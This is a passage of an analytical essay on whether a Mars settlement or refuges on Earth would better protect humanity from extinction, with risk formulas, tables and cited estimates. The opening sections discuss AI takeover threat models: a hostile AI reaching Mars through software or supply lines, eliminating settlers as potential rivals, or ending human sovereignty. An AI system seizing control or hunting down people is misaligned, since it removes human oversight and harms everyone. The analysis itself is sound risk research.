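On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Dwarkesh Patel asked Musk why a hostile version of Grok, the AI made by Musk's company, wouldn't follow people to Mars. Musk answered that he wasn't sure AI was the main risk he worried about. He said it mattered that consciousness and intelligence spread, and that most intelligence in the future would be AI. Patel asked whether the mission would then succeed even if something happened to the humans, so long as AI survived on Mars. Musk agreed, but added that he was "very pro-human" and wanted people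 to be "along for the ride".

That answer changes what the settlement is meant to protect. A few robots and computers on Mars might be enough if the aim is for some intelligence to survive, and nobody would need farms, nurseries or several metres of soil overhead. But he had not answered the question for anyone who wants people to survive. Defenders of a Mars refuge have three better replies.

Settlers could try to isolate themselves from an AI takeover on Earth by refusing software sent from there, running vital equipment on simple controllers that accept no outside commands, and cutting the radio link if Earth fell silent or began to behave strangely. Distance would help a little, because the signal delay would prevent real-time control of machines on Mars from Earth, but it would not slow a program already installed there. The settlers would have to judge whether their own AI was trustworthy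 before they left, and if people on Earth could do that reliably, the takeover might never have happened.

Isolation also conflicts with the quickest way to build a settlement. The shortest timelines depend on AI to design factories and run robots, and those robots would need new chips and updates from Earth for decades. Building a settlement without advanced AI would take far more people and probably a century or more. AI may also spread into space. Musk predicts that AI will mainly run in orbit by the early 2030s, according to Ma (2026). Musk's dates are rarely reliable, but if he is even partly right, ships and supplies bound for Mars would pass through the same regions as the computers the settlers hoped to escape.

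Perhaps an AI in control of Earth would have no reason to attack a distant settlement. Musk argues that an AI built to understand the universe would keep people because they are more interesting than rocks. He points out that humans could wipe out chimpanzees but set aside reserves for them instead. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that rocks are the wrong comparison, because an AI that valued interesting things could use the same matter and energy to make something more interesting than people. Musk said that his hopes for Grok were probabilities, not certainties.

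An AI might also have a practical reason to attack the settlement. Settlers who could build rockets and computers could one day build a rival AI, and a system that had just removed every such danger on Earth might do the same on Mars. If it had no reason to kill harmless people, it would probably leave some alive on Earth as well, so the settlement would not be what saved the species.

The reply is strongest if people on Earth die by accident. Christiano mentions a takeover in which nobody can keep the environment habitable. AI-run industry might, for example, heat the planet or take over its farmland. Distance would then protect the settlers, as it would if an asteroid hit Earth, at least until the industry spread to Mars.

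**Time to prepare.** An attack on Mars from Earth would normally have to wait for a launch opportunity, and the crossing takes six to nine months, so settlers might have as much as three years' notice. Settlers on the Moon would have days. It is unclear what the Mars settlers could do with that time. They would be a small group with fewer factories than Earth, facing an AI system that had already defeated eight billion people and could use the same three years to prepare. Time would be more useful if the attacking system was weak. An AI might cause the deaths of everyone on Earth, say by helping a terrorist make a disease, and then fail when its power stations went unattended. A settlement could outlive a disaster like that if the disease did not reach it.

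A settlement on Mars would save humanity from AI only if the AI were capable or destructive enough to kill everyone on Earth, even in the most remote places, yet spared the settlement or failed to reach it. This could happen in a narrow set of cases, mainly accidents or systems that destroy themselves. If everyone on Earth died, a 5 or 10 per cent chance that the settlement survived seems more sensible for AI than the 90 per cent or so that one might assume for an asteroid.

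### Threats nobody has foreseen

Supporters of settlement are right that distance can protect people from disasters nobody predicted. A laboratory accident that poisoned the whole atmosphere, or turned ordinary matter into an exotic form, might destroy Earth and leave Mars unharmed. This is an advantage over a vaccine or an asteroid tracker, each of which deals with one known danger.

The size of the advantage depends on where unforeseen dangers come from. The upper bound on natural extinction risk is low, so unknown natural threats can add little, and most unforeseen risk must come from human activity, particularly new technology. A settlement on Mars would be among the heaviest users of new technology and would import much of it from the places where it was most dangerous. Physicists have also discussed a speculative collapse of the vacuum of space, which would expand at nearly the speed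 of light and destroy every settlement in the solar system.

### Correlated failure

It is tempting to treat two homes as two independent chances. Suppose Earth has a 1 per cent chance of losing everyone in a given century and the settlement has a 10 per cent chance of dying out. If the two were independent, the chance of both would be 1 in 1,000. But if half the ways of killing everyone on Earth would also kill the settlers, the chance of losing both is

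1% × (50% + 50% × 10%) = 0.55%

which is more than five times as high. Turyshev avoids the mistake by leaving independence out of the calculation. For a settlement that is already running, the reduction in risk is simply the chance that everyone on Earth dies multiplied by conditional survival. All the links between the two places are then part of conditional survival, where planners have to estimate them.

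Turyshev argues that separation protects people only against particular causes of catastrophe, and only if the settlement has its own reserves, can replace things itself and can keep a danger out for as long as the danger lasts. A backup for a critical computer would therefore do more good if it had a different design, because an identical copy would have the same faults.

The most certain way a catastrophe on Earth could destroy a young settlement is by ending the shipments it depends on, even if no germ or missile reached Mars. Turyshev adds that a war could destroy the launch sites and institutions that a refuge depends on even if it left most people alive. The settlement could then fail while humanity survived on Earth, wasting the investment.

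Ord's estimates show how much the overall answer depends on AI. The next calculation treats all his figures as if they were extinction risks, and its survival chances are illustrative assumptions.

| Threat | Ord's estimate | Assumed conditional survival | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 5% | 0.5 points |
| Engineered pandemics | 3.3% | 70% | 2.3 points |
| Unforeseen and other human-made threats | 5.3% | 50% | 2.7 points |
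| Everything else | 0.3% | 95% | 0.3 points |

A settlement that was already self-sustaining would remove about 31 per cent of the risk. If it had a 50 per cent chance of surviving a hostile AI, it would remove about 54 per cent. Improving its chances against asteroids, volcanoes, war or climate change could not make nearly as much difference, because together they account for so little of the total risk.

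These sums have an important bias towards settlement, because they assume it is already complete. Someone who shares Christiano's view of the next three years would expect most of the AI risk to come well before any settlement could be self-sustaining.

### Catastrophes that leave people alive

Conditional survival applies only to extinction. An existential catastrophe can also leave billions of people alive but permanently unable to recover a better future, and a settlement's survival alone would not be enough to help in that case.

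Under a permanent worldwide tyranny, a free city on Mars might preserve the chance of a different future, but it would have to stay free of a government with far more people, money and rockets. According to Thiel, Musk changed his mind about Mars because he feared that a hostile government would follow the settlers there as surely as AI would. A regime that lasted for centuries would have plenty of time to follow them. While the settlers still needed cargo from Earth, it could also control them without invading, by threatening to withhold shipments.

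The settlers might also produce a tyranny of their own. The astrobiologist Charles Cockell has argued that people who depend on a machine for air are easy to coerce, because whoever runs the machine has power over them. A dissident in a sealed town can't simply leave. So even if a settlement outlived freedom on Earth, it might not be free itself.

An AI takeover that left people alive raises the same difficulty. Christiano says such a takeover would still be "sort of the end of human sovereignty and self-determination". An independent settlement would then be valuable only if it kept control over its own affairs. It would face the same obstacles as in a deadly takeover, except that an AI willing to leave people alive on Earth might be more willing to leave Mars alone.

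A settlement could be more helpful if civilisation on Earth collapsed and the survivors could not rebuild on their own. Earth would still be habitable, so settlers could send seeds, machines and teachers, and might restart industry there more easily than they had built it on Mars. They would need working ships and a reason to help, and the survivors would need to let them land. A settlement might be able to help long before it had a million people, but it would have to last without supplies from Earth until the return journey was possible.

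## How the completion date changes the risk reduced

If a settlement were already self-sustaining, it would remove about 31 per cent of the risk in Ord's estimates, given the survival chances assumed above. While people are still building it, it removes little or none. Turyshev allows for this by adding up the danger year by year:

risk removed = sum over all years of (chance that everyone on Earth dies in that year × chance that the settlement is ready by then and lives on)

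In symbols, Turyshev writes the sum as an integral:

Δ*p* = ∫₀ᵀ *f*(*t*) *q*(*t*) d*t*

Here *T* is the number of years considered, *f*(*t*) is the chance per year that Earth's population is lost at time *t*, and *q*(*t*) is the settlement's conditional survival at that time. Suppose that *q* is zero until the settlement is finished and constant afterwards. The formula then has three factors:

risk removed = total risk × share of it still to come at completion × conditional survival

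Turyshev gives an example with made-up numbers. There is a 1 per cent chance that everyone on Earth dies, spread evenly over a century. A settlement takes 30 years to finish and then has a 90 per cent chance of surviving such a catastrophe. It would reduce the risk of extinction by 1% × 70% × 0.9, or 0.63 percentage points. If it existed today, the reduction would be 0.90 points. Each year of delay lowers the reduction by 0.009 points, which is about a 1 in 11,000 chance of extinction. If the settlement took 45 years, the short end of the estimated range of lead times, it would reduce the risk by 0.50 points. If it took 100 years, it would not reduce the risk, because the century would be over.

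*The goodness of being multi-planetary*, a post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog, argues that a settled Mars would at least halve the total risk to humanity if the risk per year stayed the same. With Turyshev's numbers, the total risk over the century would fall by at least half only if people finished the settlement within about 44 years.

### When the danger comes

The example spreads the risk evenly over time, but the risk could be concentrated early or late. The table shows how much of the risk would still be to come when the settlement was finished, under four illustrative risk patterns. It covers 200 years because the settlement could take more than a century.

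| Years to completion | Flat | Rising (doubles every 50 years) | Rising, then falling (peaks in year 50, over by year 100) | Falling (halves every 15 years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 88% | 97% | 88% | 31% |
| 45 | 78% | 94% | 60% | 13% |
| 100 | 50% | 80% | 0% | 1% |
| 170 | 15% | 36% | 0% | 0.03% |

The rows show the best case, the short end of the range, a rough planning figure and the long end. The planning figure has some independent support. *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?* cites a 2019 paper by Cannon and Britt for the claim that a Mars colony able to feed a million people would take at least 100 years to build.

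In the last column, 25 per cent of the risk remains after 30 years, 10 per cent after 50 and 1 per cent after 100. A settlement that took a century to build and had a conditional survival of 0.9 would therefore reduce a flat risk by 45 per cent, but a falling one by less than 1 per cent.

Natural threats are the best example of a flat risk. They are what Nick Bostrom called state risks, which people face for as long as they remain in a situation. *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because there is another year in which it could happen. A settlement that takes a long time to build is still useful against such a threat. If a flat risk lasted 1,000 years, a settlement finished in year 100 would be in place for about 90 per cent of the risk. Delay also adds little risk, because natural risks are so small. Snyder-Beattie,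 Ord and Bonsall used the record of our genus to set an upper limit of 1 in 870,000 a year. At that rate, finishing ten years late would add about a 1 in 87,000 chance of extinction.

A step risk comes from moving to a new situation, and advanced AI is the usual example. The danger depends on how the change goes, and may be no greater if the change takes longer. For a single step, the formula becomes

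risk removed = danger of the step × chance that it comes after completion × conditional survival

Suppose superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of extinction and has a 20 per cent chance of arriving after the settlement is finished. If the settlement had a 5 per cent chance of surviving a catastrophe that would otherwise cause extinction, it would reduce the risk from 10 per cent to 9.9 per cent.

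New technology could also make risk rise. Practical Ethics points out that nuclear weapons, designer pathogens and ways of nudging asteroids did not exist a century ago, and expects more such inventions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, argue that risk could rise and then fall, because a richer society is willing to sacrifice more for safety. They find that faster growth usually makes catastrophe less likely overall, since humanity spends less time at each dangerous stage and reaches the safe period sooner. If they are right, a settlement would do little to reduce risk if it were finished after the safe period began. Faster growth would bring that period forward, though it would probably speed up construction too.

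### What forecasters imply about timing

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament gives a rough idea of how forecasters expected extinction risk to be spread over time. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, lists the superforecasters' median chance of extinction as 0.01 per cent by 2030, 0.3 per cent by 2050 and 1 per cent by 2100. From 2030 on, the risk is almost flat at about 0.014 per cent a year. A settlement finished in 2071, 45 years from now, would be in place for the years that carry about 41 per cent of the risk up to 2100.

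The AI experts and the superforecasters disagree about whether the risk from AI alone will rise or fall, as well as about its size. The experts' figures imply a yearly risk of 0.054 per cent between 2030 and 2050, falling to 0.038 per cent in the second half of the century. The superforecasters' yearly risk is much lower but rises nearly fivefold between the same periods. After the tournament, the institute asked what would happen if artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that could cheaply replace all human labour, arrived by 2070. The superforecasters then gave a 1 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 and 3 per cent by 2200, so two-thirds of the risk up to 2200 would come after 2100. The experts gave 6 and 7 per cent, so only a seventh would come after 2100.

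These forecasts are old, and the superforecasters expected AI to progress slowly. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that they gave a 1 per cent chance that Bostrom would say by 2030 that artificial general intelligence existed, and that their forecasts of computing costs and of spending on the largest training runs had already proved inaccurate. Recent warnings from AI researchers place most of the danger much earlier. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10 per cent. A self-sustaining settlement could not be finished within a decade, so it would not affect that risk.

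A very high risk comes early even if the yearly danger never changes. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* explains the difference between hazard, the danger in a given year if humanity has survived until then, and event density, the chance as seen from today that the end comes in that year. Turyshev's *f*(*t*) is the event density, which is

hazard in year *t* × chance of surviving until year *t*

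For a risk of 1 per cent a century, the two are nearly the same. But if the hazard were a steady 10 per cent a year, Earth's population would have a 7 per cent chance of lasting 25 years and less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting 45, so almost all the danger would come before anyone finished a settlement.

The 10 per cent figure is close to Christiano's estimate for the coming year, and Constantin reports that Christiano would put it significantly higher if developers raced ahead without precautions. But the estimate is for takeover rather than extinction, and Christiano did not say that the yearly risk would stay that high.

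### Counting only the threats a settlement would outlive

The next table combines completion dates with the threat estimates over the century that Ord's figures cover. As before, it treats his figures as extinction risks and uses the same assumed survival chances.

| Case | Risk removed (percentage points) | Share of all risk |
|---|---|---|
| Finished today, certain to outlive everything | 18.9 | 100% |
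| Finished today, with the assumed survival chances | 5.8 | 31% |
| Finished in 45 years, all risks flat | 3.2 | 17% |
| Finished in 45 years, with AI, engineered pandemics and unforeseen or other human-made threats halving every 15 years | 0.8 | 4% |
| Finished in 100 years | 0 | 0% |

The timing of AI risk has little direct effect on these totals, because settlers would have very little chance of surviving a hostile AI even if they were ready for one. If AI risk halved every 15 years and everything else stayed flat, a settlement finished in 45 years would remove 2.9 points instead of 3.2. The timing of engineered pandemics and unforeseen threats matters most, because they account for most of the 5.8 points.

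AI risk has a larger indirect effect, because humanity must survive the earlier dangers before a settlement can protect it from the later ones. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts the chance of human extinction within three years at 70 per cent if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Accepting that figure means multiplying every later benefit of a settlement by 0.3.

A settlement finished today would remove 59 per cent of the non-AI risk in Ord's estimates, and one finished in 45 years would remove about 32 per cent if that risk were constant over time. But forecasters disagree about how much each threat contributes to that risk. Ord thinks an engineered pandemic is more than thirty times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from nuclear war by 2100 at 0.074 per cent, about seven times the chance from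 an engineered pathogen. With their figures and the same survival chances, a finished settlement would remove about 0.1 percentage points of risk from the named threats, most of it from nuclear war.

The superforecasters put the chance of extinction from all causes at 1 per cent. Asked separately about named threats, they gave probabilities that add up to less than half of that. If the rest comes from unforeseen dangers, a settlement might remove more risk, but nobody can say how much.

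### Which input matters most

A simple test changes one input at a time from a starting case with illustrative numbers. The risk is spread evenly over 200 years, and half of it comes from AI. The settlement is finished in 100 years and has a 5 per cent chance of surviving an AI catastrophe and a 60 per cent chance of surviving any other kind. In this case, the settlement removes 16 per cent of the risk.

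| Input changed | Less favourable value | Risk removed | More favourable value | Risk removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern of risk | Halves every 15 years | 0.3% | Doubles every 50 years | 26% |
| AI's share of the risk | 90% | 5% | 10% | 27% |
| Completion date | 170 years | 5% | 45 years | 25% |
| Conditional survival against other threats | 0.3 | 9% | 0.9 | 24% |

The pattern of risk over time has by far the largest effect on how much risk a settlement removes. The completion date and the share of risk from AI matter about equally, and conditional survival matters somewhat less. This ranking depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs, since a settlement with a conditional survival of zero would remove no risk, whatever the other inputs were.

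The completion date matters much more if risk is falling. If the danger halves every 15 years, each 15-year delay also halves the benefit of a settlement. Raising the conditional survival probability from 0.6 to 1 would make up for only 11 years of delay.

Builders may therefore have to choose between speed and quality. Suppose they could finish a settlement with a conditional survival of 0.5 in 45 years, or one with a conditional survival of 0.9 in 100 years. Against a flat risk over 200 years, the slower one would remove 45 per cent of the risk and the quicker one 39 per cent. Against the falling risk, the slower one would remove less than 1 per cent and the quicker one 6 per cent. Builders who didn't know which kind of risk they faced would do best to finish a basic settlement and then improve it.

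The table omits the total risk because doubling it doubles the percentage points removed and leaves the share unchanged. The total risk does affect whether a settlement is worth its cost, and it is very hard to estimate. In a survey of the public discussed under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, people who gave their answers as odds, such as 1 in a million, put the risk about a million times lower than people who gave percentages. Institute staff thought the wording had less effect on the tournament's forecasters, but they had not tested this.

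### What the simple calculation leaves out

A large stockpile could give even an unfinished settlement some chance of surviving alone. Turyshev's full formula allows for this, because *q*(*t*) can rise gradually. If it climbs in a straight line from 0 in year 20 to 0.9 in year 45, instead of jumping to 0.9 in year 45, the risk removed rises from 70 to 75 per cent against a flat risk over 200 years, and from 11 to 21 per cent against the falling risk. If danger is greatest early on, early stockpiles and spare-parts workshops could therefore reduce risk as much as the final steps to independence. This assumes a gradual rise, but a settlement that lacked one indispensable skill or machine might have almost no chance until it gained it.

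The formula also covers only the loss of everyone on Earth. Disasters that leave survivors are more likely, and the superforecasters gave a 9 per cent chance that more than a tenth of humanity would die within five years at some point before 2100. Settlers might then help the survivors to rebuild, and *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity* (2022) proposes storing data on the Moon for the same purpose. This benefit needs its own sum:

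extra risk removed = chance of collapse × chance that survivors never recover × share of those failures that settlers would prevent

With illustrative values of 5 per cent, 10 per cent and a half, a working settlement would reduce the risk by another 0.25 percentage points, more than a third of the 0.63 in Turyshev's example. The largest uncertainty is how often survivors would fail to recover without help. If they nearly always recovered, the extra benefit would be close to zero.

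Building a settlement could also change the danger on Earth. Turyshev says the formula must include any such change, and planners must subtract any new risk the programme creates. The programme might take money and engineers away from preventing pandemics, or give more countries rockets that could be used as weapons. In the falling-risk case, a settlement finished in 45 years with a conditional survival of 0.9 removes 11 per cent of the risk. Making extinction on Earth 13 per cent more likely throughout would cancel that benefit. If the risk were flat over 200 years, the danger on Earth would have to more than triple to cancel the benefit.

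The effect could also be positive, because sealed habitats developed for Mars might protect people on Earth, as a reply under the Practical Ethics post suggests. In the falling-risk case, a by-product that cut the danger on Earth by a tenth from the start would do almost as much good as the settlement itself, and the benefit would begin decades before the settlement was ready.

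## Refuges on Earth as the alternative

Critics of settlement argue that a refuge on Earth would protect people from nearly everything a settlement would, decades sooner and for a small fraction of the cost, because anyone who can build a sealed habitat on Mars can build one on Earth first, without rockets. Even after a nuclear war or an asteroid impact, Earth would still have air, oceans of water and full gravity, so nobody would need to wait a generation to learn whether children could grow up in a refuge. People could leave once conditions outside improved, so the refuge would only have to keep them alive for years or decades, whereas a settlement has to last indefinitely.

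Arbital's *Establishing a permanent off-Earth colony*, a page on a former debating website, records an exchange about this claim. A supporter of settlement compared humanity to a computer server, which operators back up with a second machine because even a very reliable one can fail unexpectedly. The supporter conceded that the Moon is a much worse place to live than Earth, whereas a second server can be as good as the first. Nathan Bouscal reported wide agreement that a colony would do little against hostile AI, but said supporters expected it to help with almost every other risk. Robert Wiblin replied that a Mars colony could help, but that people could get something similarly valuable on Earth for far less money and effort.

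Paul Crowley then suggested that the two sides should argue about whether a self-sustaining colony would reduce the risk much more than "an equally well funded system of disaster shelters on Earth". This is the right comparison. If a settlement costs a trillion dollars, it has to reduce the risk more than a trillion dollars' worth of refuges built to several designs in many places.

### Bunkers

Governments have built many bunkers, but few could keep people alive through a long catastrophe. Switzerland has shelter space for its whole population, with about four and a half months of food (Beckstead 2015, *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*). That is enough to wait out the worst of the fallout from a nuclear war, but not several years without harvests.

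Jebari (2014), in *Existential Risks*, proposed an underground refuge that would always be occupied. An empty bunker is little use against a disease with a long symptom-free period, because people could carry the germ in before anyone knew about it. The refuge would house about 150 people, chosen by lot like jurors, who would each serve for a year after some weeks in quarantine. They would farm under lamps, keep fish and get power from a small reactor that runs for 30 years without refuelling. Frozen embryos would add genetic diversity. The occupants could lock the door from inside, and opening it might take a majority vote.

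Jebari also wants the location to be a state secret, but a yearly draft would make that secret hard to keep. After 30 years, about 4,500 former residents would know where it was, and some might try to return in a crisis.

Jebari bases the refuge's cost on an American Ohio-class nuclear missile submarine, which has a similar crew and costs about $2 billion. Even at ten times that price, the refuge would be far cheaper than a Moon colony of 80 people, which he estimates would cost $700 billion to build and $150 billion a year to run. He got the lunar figures by multiplying an estimate for a four-person base by 20, which probably overstates the cost, since a larger base would share equipment and rockets have become cheaper since 2014. At the hypothetical $100 per kilogram used earlier for shipping to Mars, delivering 30 tonnes of equipment for each of 5,000 settlers would cost only $15 billion.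 But that excludes the cost of developing the equipment, and Jebari's $700 billion excludes the industry that would make his colony self-sufficient.

*Should We Colonize Space To Mitigate X-Risk?* (Nick D and Rob S, 2019) is a joint essay on the blog Slate Star Codex by two writers who disagreed about settlement ("X-risk" is short for existential risk). They estimated that a refuge for 4,000 families would cost about $250,000 per family, or $1 billion in total, based on the price of a very large office building. For Mars, they took Musk's range of $100 billion to $10 trillion for a million people and scaled it down to 16,000 people, which gave $1.6 billion to $160 billion for transport alone.

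Neither figure is reliable. An office building has no farm, reactor or airtight shell, and Biosphere 2 cost roughly $150 million for eight people, though much of that went on a rainforest and an ocean that a refuge could do without. The Mars figure assumes that 16,000 people could run every industry they need. William Dempster, Biosphere 2's chief engineer, told the pair that a habitat that also had to produce its own energy and everything else Biosphere 2 got from outside would be "orders of magnitude more challenging". That applies to a fully independent refuge on Earth as well as to one on Mars.

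In *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra (2015) call complete isolation from Earth's surface the gold standard for a refuge, whether underground, underwater or in space. One of the main difficulties underground is getting rid of heat. At the 11.8 kilowatts per person that Turyshev's settlers use, 150 people would need about 1.8 megawatts of electricity, and at his assumed efficiency their reactor would produce nearly 9 megawatts of heat in all. The occupants would have to pass this heat into groundwater, rock or ice without opening a route for contamination.

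### Submarines

*Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe* (Turchin and Green, 2017) proposes using nuclear submarines as refuges, because navies already have them and they can hide, move and make their own oxygen and fresh water. Submarines can also release their heat into the sea. Their crews usually return after about three months because the food runs out.

Turchin and Green calculate how long an Ohio-class submarine could last if supplies replaced its 24 missiles. The missiles weigh 59 tonnes each, or 1,416 tonnes in total. A crew of 155 using 5 kilograms each a day would use 775 kilograms a day, so the same weight of supplies would last 1,827 days, or about five years. Turchin and Green think a submarine could also go about five years without a major overhaul in port. Corrosion and worn parts would then force the crew ashore even if they had food left.

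The cheapest step is to make small changes to submarines already on patrol. For $1 million to $100 million, navies could stock them with seeds, tools and instructions for rebuilding, and recruit enough women for a crew to start a new population. Converting a retired submarine would cost up to about $1 billion. Turchin and Green's most ambitious single vessel is an "ark" for 2,000 to 5,000 people. They list it at $20 billion in one place but say elsewhere that it might cost as much as $100 billion. They estimate that a space refuge would cost more than $1 trillion, enough to pay for at least ten arks, or fifty of Jebari's refuges at his higher price.

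They estimate that submarines would have a 1 to 10 per cent chance of saving humanity in a catastrophe, depending on the event, and consider refuges a "Plan B" that is worse than preventing disasters.

### Island nations

An island nation chosen as a refuge would already have a port, hospitals, farms and a government. In a 2020 paper in *Risk Analysis*, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson scored 20 island states on their location, population, resources and society. They ranked Australia first as a refuge from an extreme pandemic, followed by New Zealand and Iceland.

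The COVID-19 pandemic was a partial test of refuges on Earth. SpaceWar's *How will humans survive a global catastrophe?* (2022) reports on a paper arguing that China and Western Australia served as successful refuges for the pandemic's first two years. Neither is an island, so a refuge may not need to be one if its government controls who enters. But the test was mild, because COVID-19 killed a small share of those it infected and both places kept trading with the outside world.

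Islands have weaknesses that a sealed refuge would not. *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2018) lists tsunamis and diseases carried by birds among them. Islands can also depend on trade. New Zealand grows far more food than it eats but imports all its refined fuel, so if trade stopped, its farmers would have to find another way to run tractors and lorries. A settlement off Earth would also have to cope without imports if supply ships stopped coming, but New Zealanders would have fertile soil, breathable air and about five million people.

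### Food without sunlight

A nuclear war, a supervolcano or an asteroid impact would kill most of its victims through hunger, so protecting a few hundred people in a bunker would do much less good than feeding the survivors outside. Researchers have studied foods that need little or no sunlight, such as sugar from wood fibre and protein from bacteria. In *Resilient foods for preventing global famine*, García Martínez, Behr and colleagues (2024) review such foods for both a nuclear winter and a collapse of infrastructure. Denkenberger, Pearce and colleagues (2019) estimated in *Food without sun* that if alternative foods cost $8 per kilogram, about 70 per cent of people would live through such a food crisis, and more than four billion lives would be saved.

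The same research could make a sealed refuge easier to run. In Turyshev's lamp-lit farm, only 1.8 per cent of the electricity ends up as energy in food. García Martínez, Lazouski and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways of making food from carbon dioxide and found that factory-made fats and bacteria fed on hydrogen both exceed 10 per cent. At 10 per cent, the power needed to produce calories for 150 people would fall from about 1 megawatt to 180 kilowatts, a saving that would be just as useful on Mars. People could not live on bacteria and fat alone for long, but a small farm could supply the rest of their diet.

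### Shelters against engineered organisms

*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), a study from the RAND research institute, considers three near-worst-case attacks on the United States. The hardest to escape is a "saturating" attack, in which a pathogen multiplies and persists in the environment. Masks and vaccines might not be enough because the pathogen would be in the soil and air everywhere. Patel and colleagues suggest safe zones with filtered air kept at a slightly higher pressure than outside, so that any leak blows outwards, and sealed suits for working outside the zones. They judge these defences plausible but call for prototypes and tests. Their analysis also assumes that the government acts swiftly and the public cooperates.

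Mirror bacteria, which immune systems might fail to recognise, could cause a catastrophe like this. *Last Line of Defense* (2024) proposes small pressurised tents fed through several air filters in a row, inside an ordinary building that keeps off the wind. If four people together draw in 160 cubic metres of air a day for a year, and each cubic metre holds ten million bacteria, about as many as in the worst dust storms, around 600 billion bacteria would reach the filters. To have a 99 per cent chance of stopping them all, the filters must let through no more than one in 60 trillion.

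The proposal's target is to let through no more than one particle in 100 trillion. A good single filter lets through about one in 2,000, so five in a row would be enough if each worked as well as the first. When researchers at Los Alamos tested filters in series on plutonium dust, an average of one particle in a trillion got through, a hundred times more than the target. Materials would cost roughly $10,000 a person, so governments could shelter many people in the tents. But if the bacteria killed crops and forests outside, the occupants would need another source of food when their stores ran out. The proposal says that, for now, most effort should go into preventing such a disaster.

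The table compares the designs. The estimates come from different years and cover different things, so only large differences between them mean much.

| Refuge | People | How long it lasts without outside supplies | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressurised tent | 4 to 6 | About a year | $10,000 a person for materials |
| Converted submarine | 100 to 300 | Up to 5 years | Up to $1 billion |
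| Jebari's underground refuge | 150 | Decades | $2 billion to $20 billion |
| Submarine ark | 2,000 to 5,000 | 10 to 100 years | $20 billion to $100 billion |
| Island nation | Hundreds of thousands to millions | Depends on fuel and spare parts | Little beyond border control and stockpiles |
| Jebari's Moon colony | 80 | Not self-sufficient at this price | $700 billion, plus $150 billion a year |

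### How often a refuge would matter

Beckstead doubts that purpose-built refuges would often matter. In his view, one would make a difference only if a catastrophe happened, the occupants survived it, and they could then help civilisation recover when other survivors could not. A runaway AI or swarms of self-copying nanomachines would probably kill the occupants too. Most other disasters would leave many people alive elsewhere, including more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples who don't depend on modern industry.

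He finds only two proposed disasters in which a refuge's occupants might be the sole survivors, an engineered pandemic and a cobalt bomb (a nuclear weapon designed to leave long-lasting fallout). He doubts that either would kill everyone outside. A refuge might do more good by keeping a well-organised group together with food, tools and skills while other survivors were scattered. Even so, he suspects that money for biosecurity, nuclear policy and emergency food would achieve more than money for refuges. Turchin and Green think he underestimates engineered pandemics, because new tools could let an attacker release several diseases at once.

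Beckstead's objection applies to settlements too. A settlement improves on a refuge only in disasters that would kill everyone on Earth, including people in the refuge, but spare the settlers.

Turchin and Green's calculations for asteroids suggest that refuges on Earth would make the difference in only a small share of impacts. Asteroids 10 kilometres across are about 30 times rarer than those of 1 kilometre, and those of 100 kilometres are 30 times rarer again. If people outside refuges would survive a 1-kilometre impact, only submarine crews would survive a 10-kilometre one and nobody on Earth would survive a 100-kilometre one, then people would survive about 97 per cent of these impacts without a refuge. Submarines would make the difference in about 3 per cent, and only a settlement off Earth would help in the remaining 0.1 per cent. Turchin and Green warn that other threats may not follow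 this pattern. For example, a physics experiment that destroyed the whole planet would kill everyone in a refuge on Earth.

### Turyshev's comparison rule

Turyshev gives a rule for choosing between a settlement and an alternative on Earth. The settlement is the better choice only if

*V* × *p* × (*q* − *e*) + extra side benefits > extra cost

Here *p* is the chance of an event that would otherwise kill everyone on Earth, *q* is the chance that the settlement survives it, and *e* is the chance that the alternative prevents humanity's extinction. *V* is the value placed on avoiding extinction, a moral judgement expressed in the same units as the costs.

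In his example, the settlement's extra cost is a thousandth of *V* and there are no extra side benefits. The rule then becomes

*p* > 0.001 ÷ (*q* − *e*)

If the settlement has a 0.9 chance of surviving and the refuge has a 0.5 chance of saving the species, the event must be more than 0.25 per cent likely to justify the settlement's extra cost. If the settlement's chance is only 0.6, the event must be more than 1 per cent likely. If the settlement is no more likely to work than the refuge, safety is no reason to pay more for it. The example assumes a fairly good refuge. With Turchin and Green's highest estimate for submarines, 0.1, the threshold for the settlement with a 0.9 chance falls to 0.125 per cent.

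Those figures leave out construction time. If the risk is spread evenly over a century, and the refuge takes five years to build and the settlement 45, the refuge would be ready for 95 per cent of the risk and the settlement for 55 per cent. Multiplying these shares by the survival chances of 0.5 and 0.9 gives 0.475 for the refuge and 0.495 for the settlement. The settlement's advantage falls from 0.4 to 0.02, so it would be the better choice only if the probability of the event exceeded 5 per cent, twenty times the original threshold. If the settlement took 50 years, the refuge would be the better choice at any level of risk.

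Side benefits could favour a settlement in space over a refuge on Earth. Baum and colleagues suggest that refuges in space could "piggyback" on missions that governments and companies would fly anyway for science, politics or profit. Funding for the refuge would then only need to cover the extra steps to independence. Submarines have the same advantage, since navies already pay for the patrols.

People could also build both. If they had already built refuges on Earth, a settlement would add

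*p* × (1 − *e*) × chance that the settlement survives when the refuges have failed

With *e* at 0.5, if the refuges had failed because of bad luck or a giant asteroid, this last chance could be 0.9 and the settlement would remove 45 per cent of the risk. If they had failed because a hostile AI was hunting down survivors, the chance might be 0.05 and the settlement would remove only 2.5 per cent.

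### The case for distance

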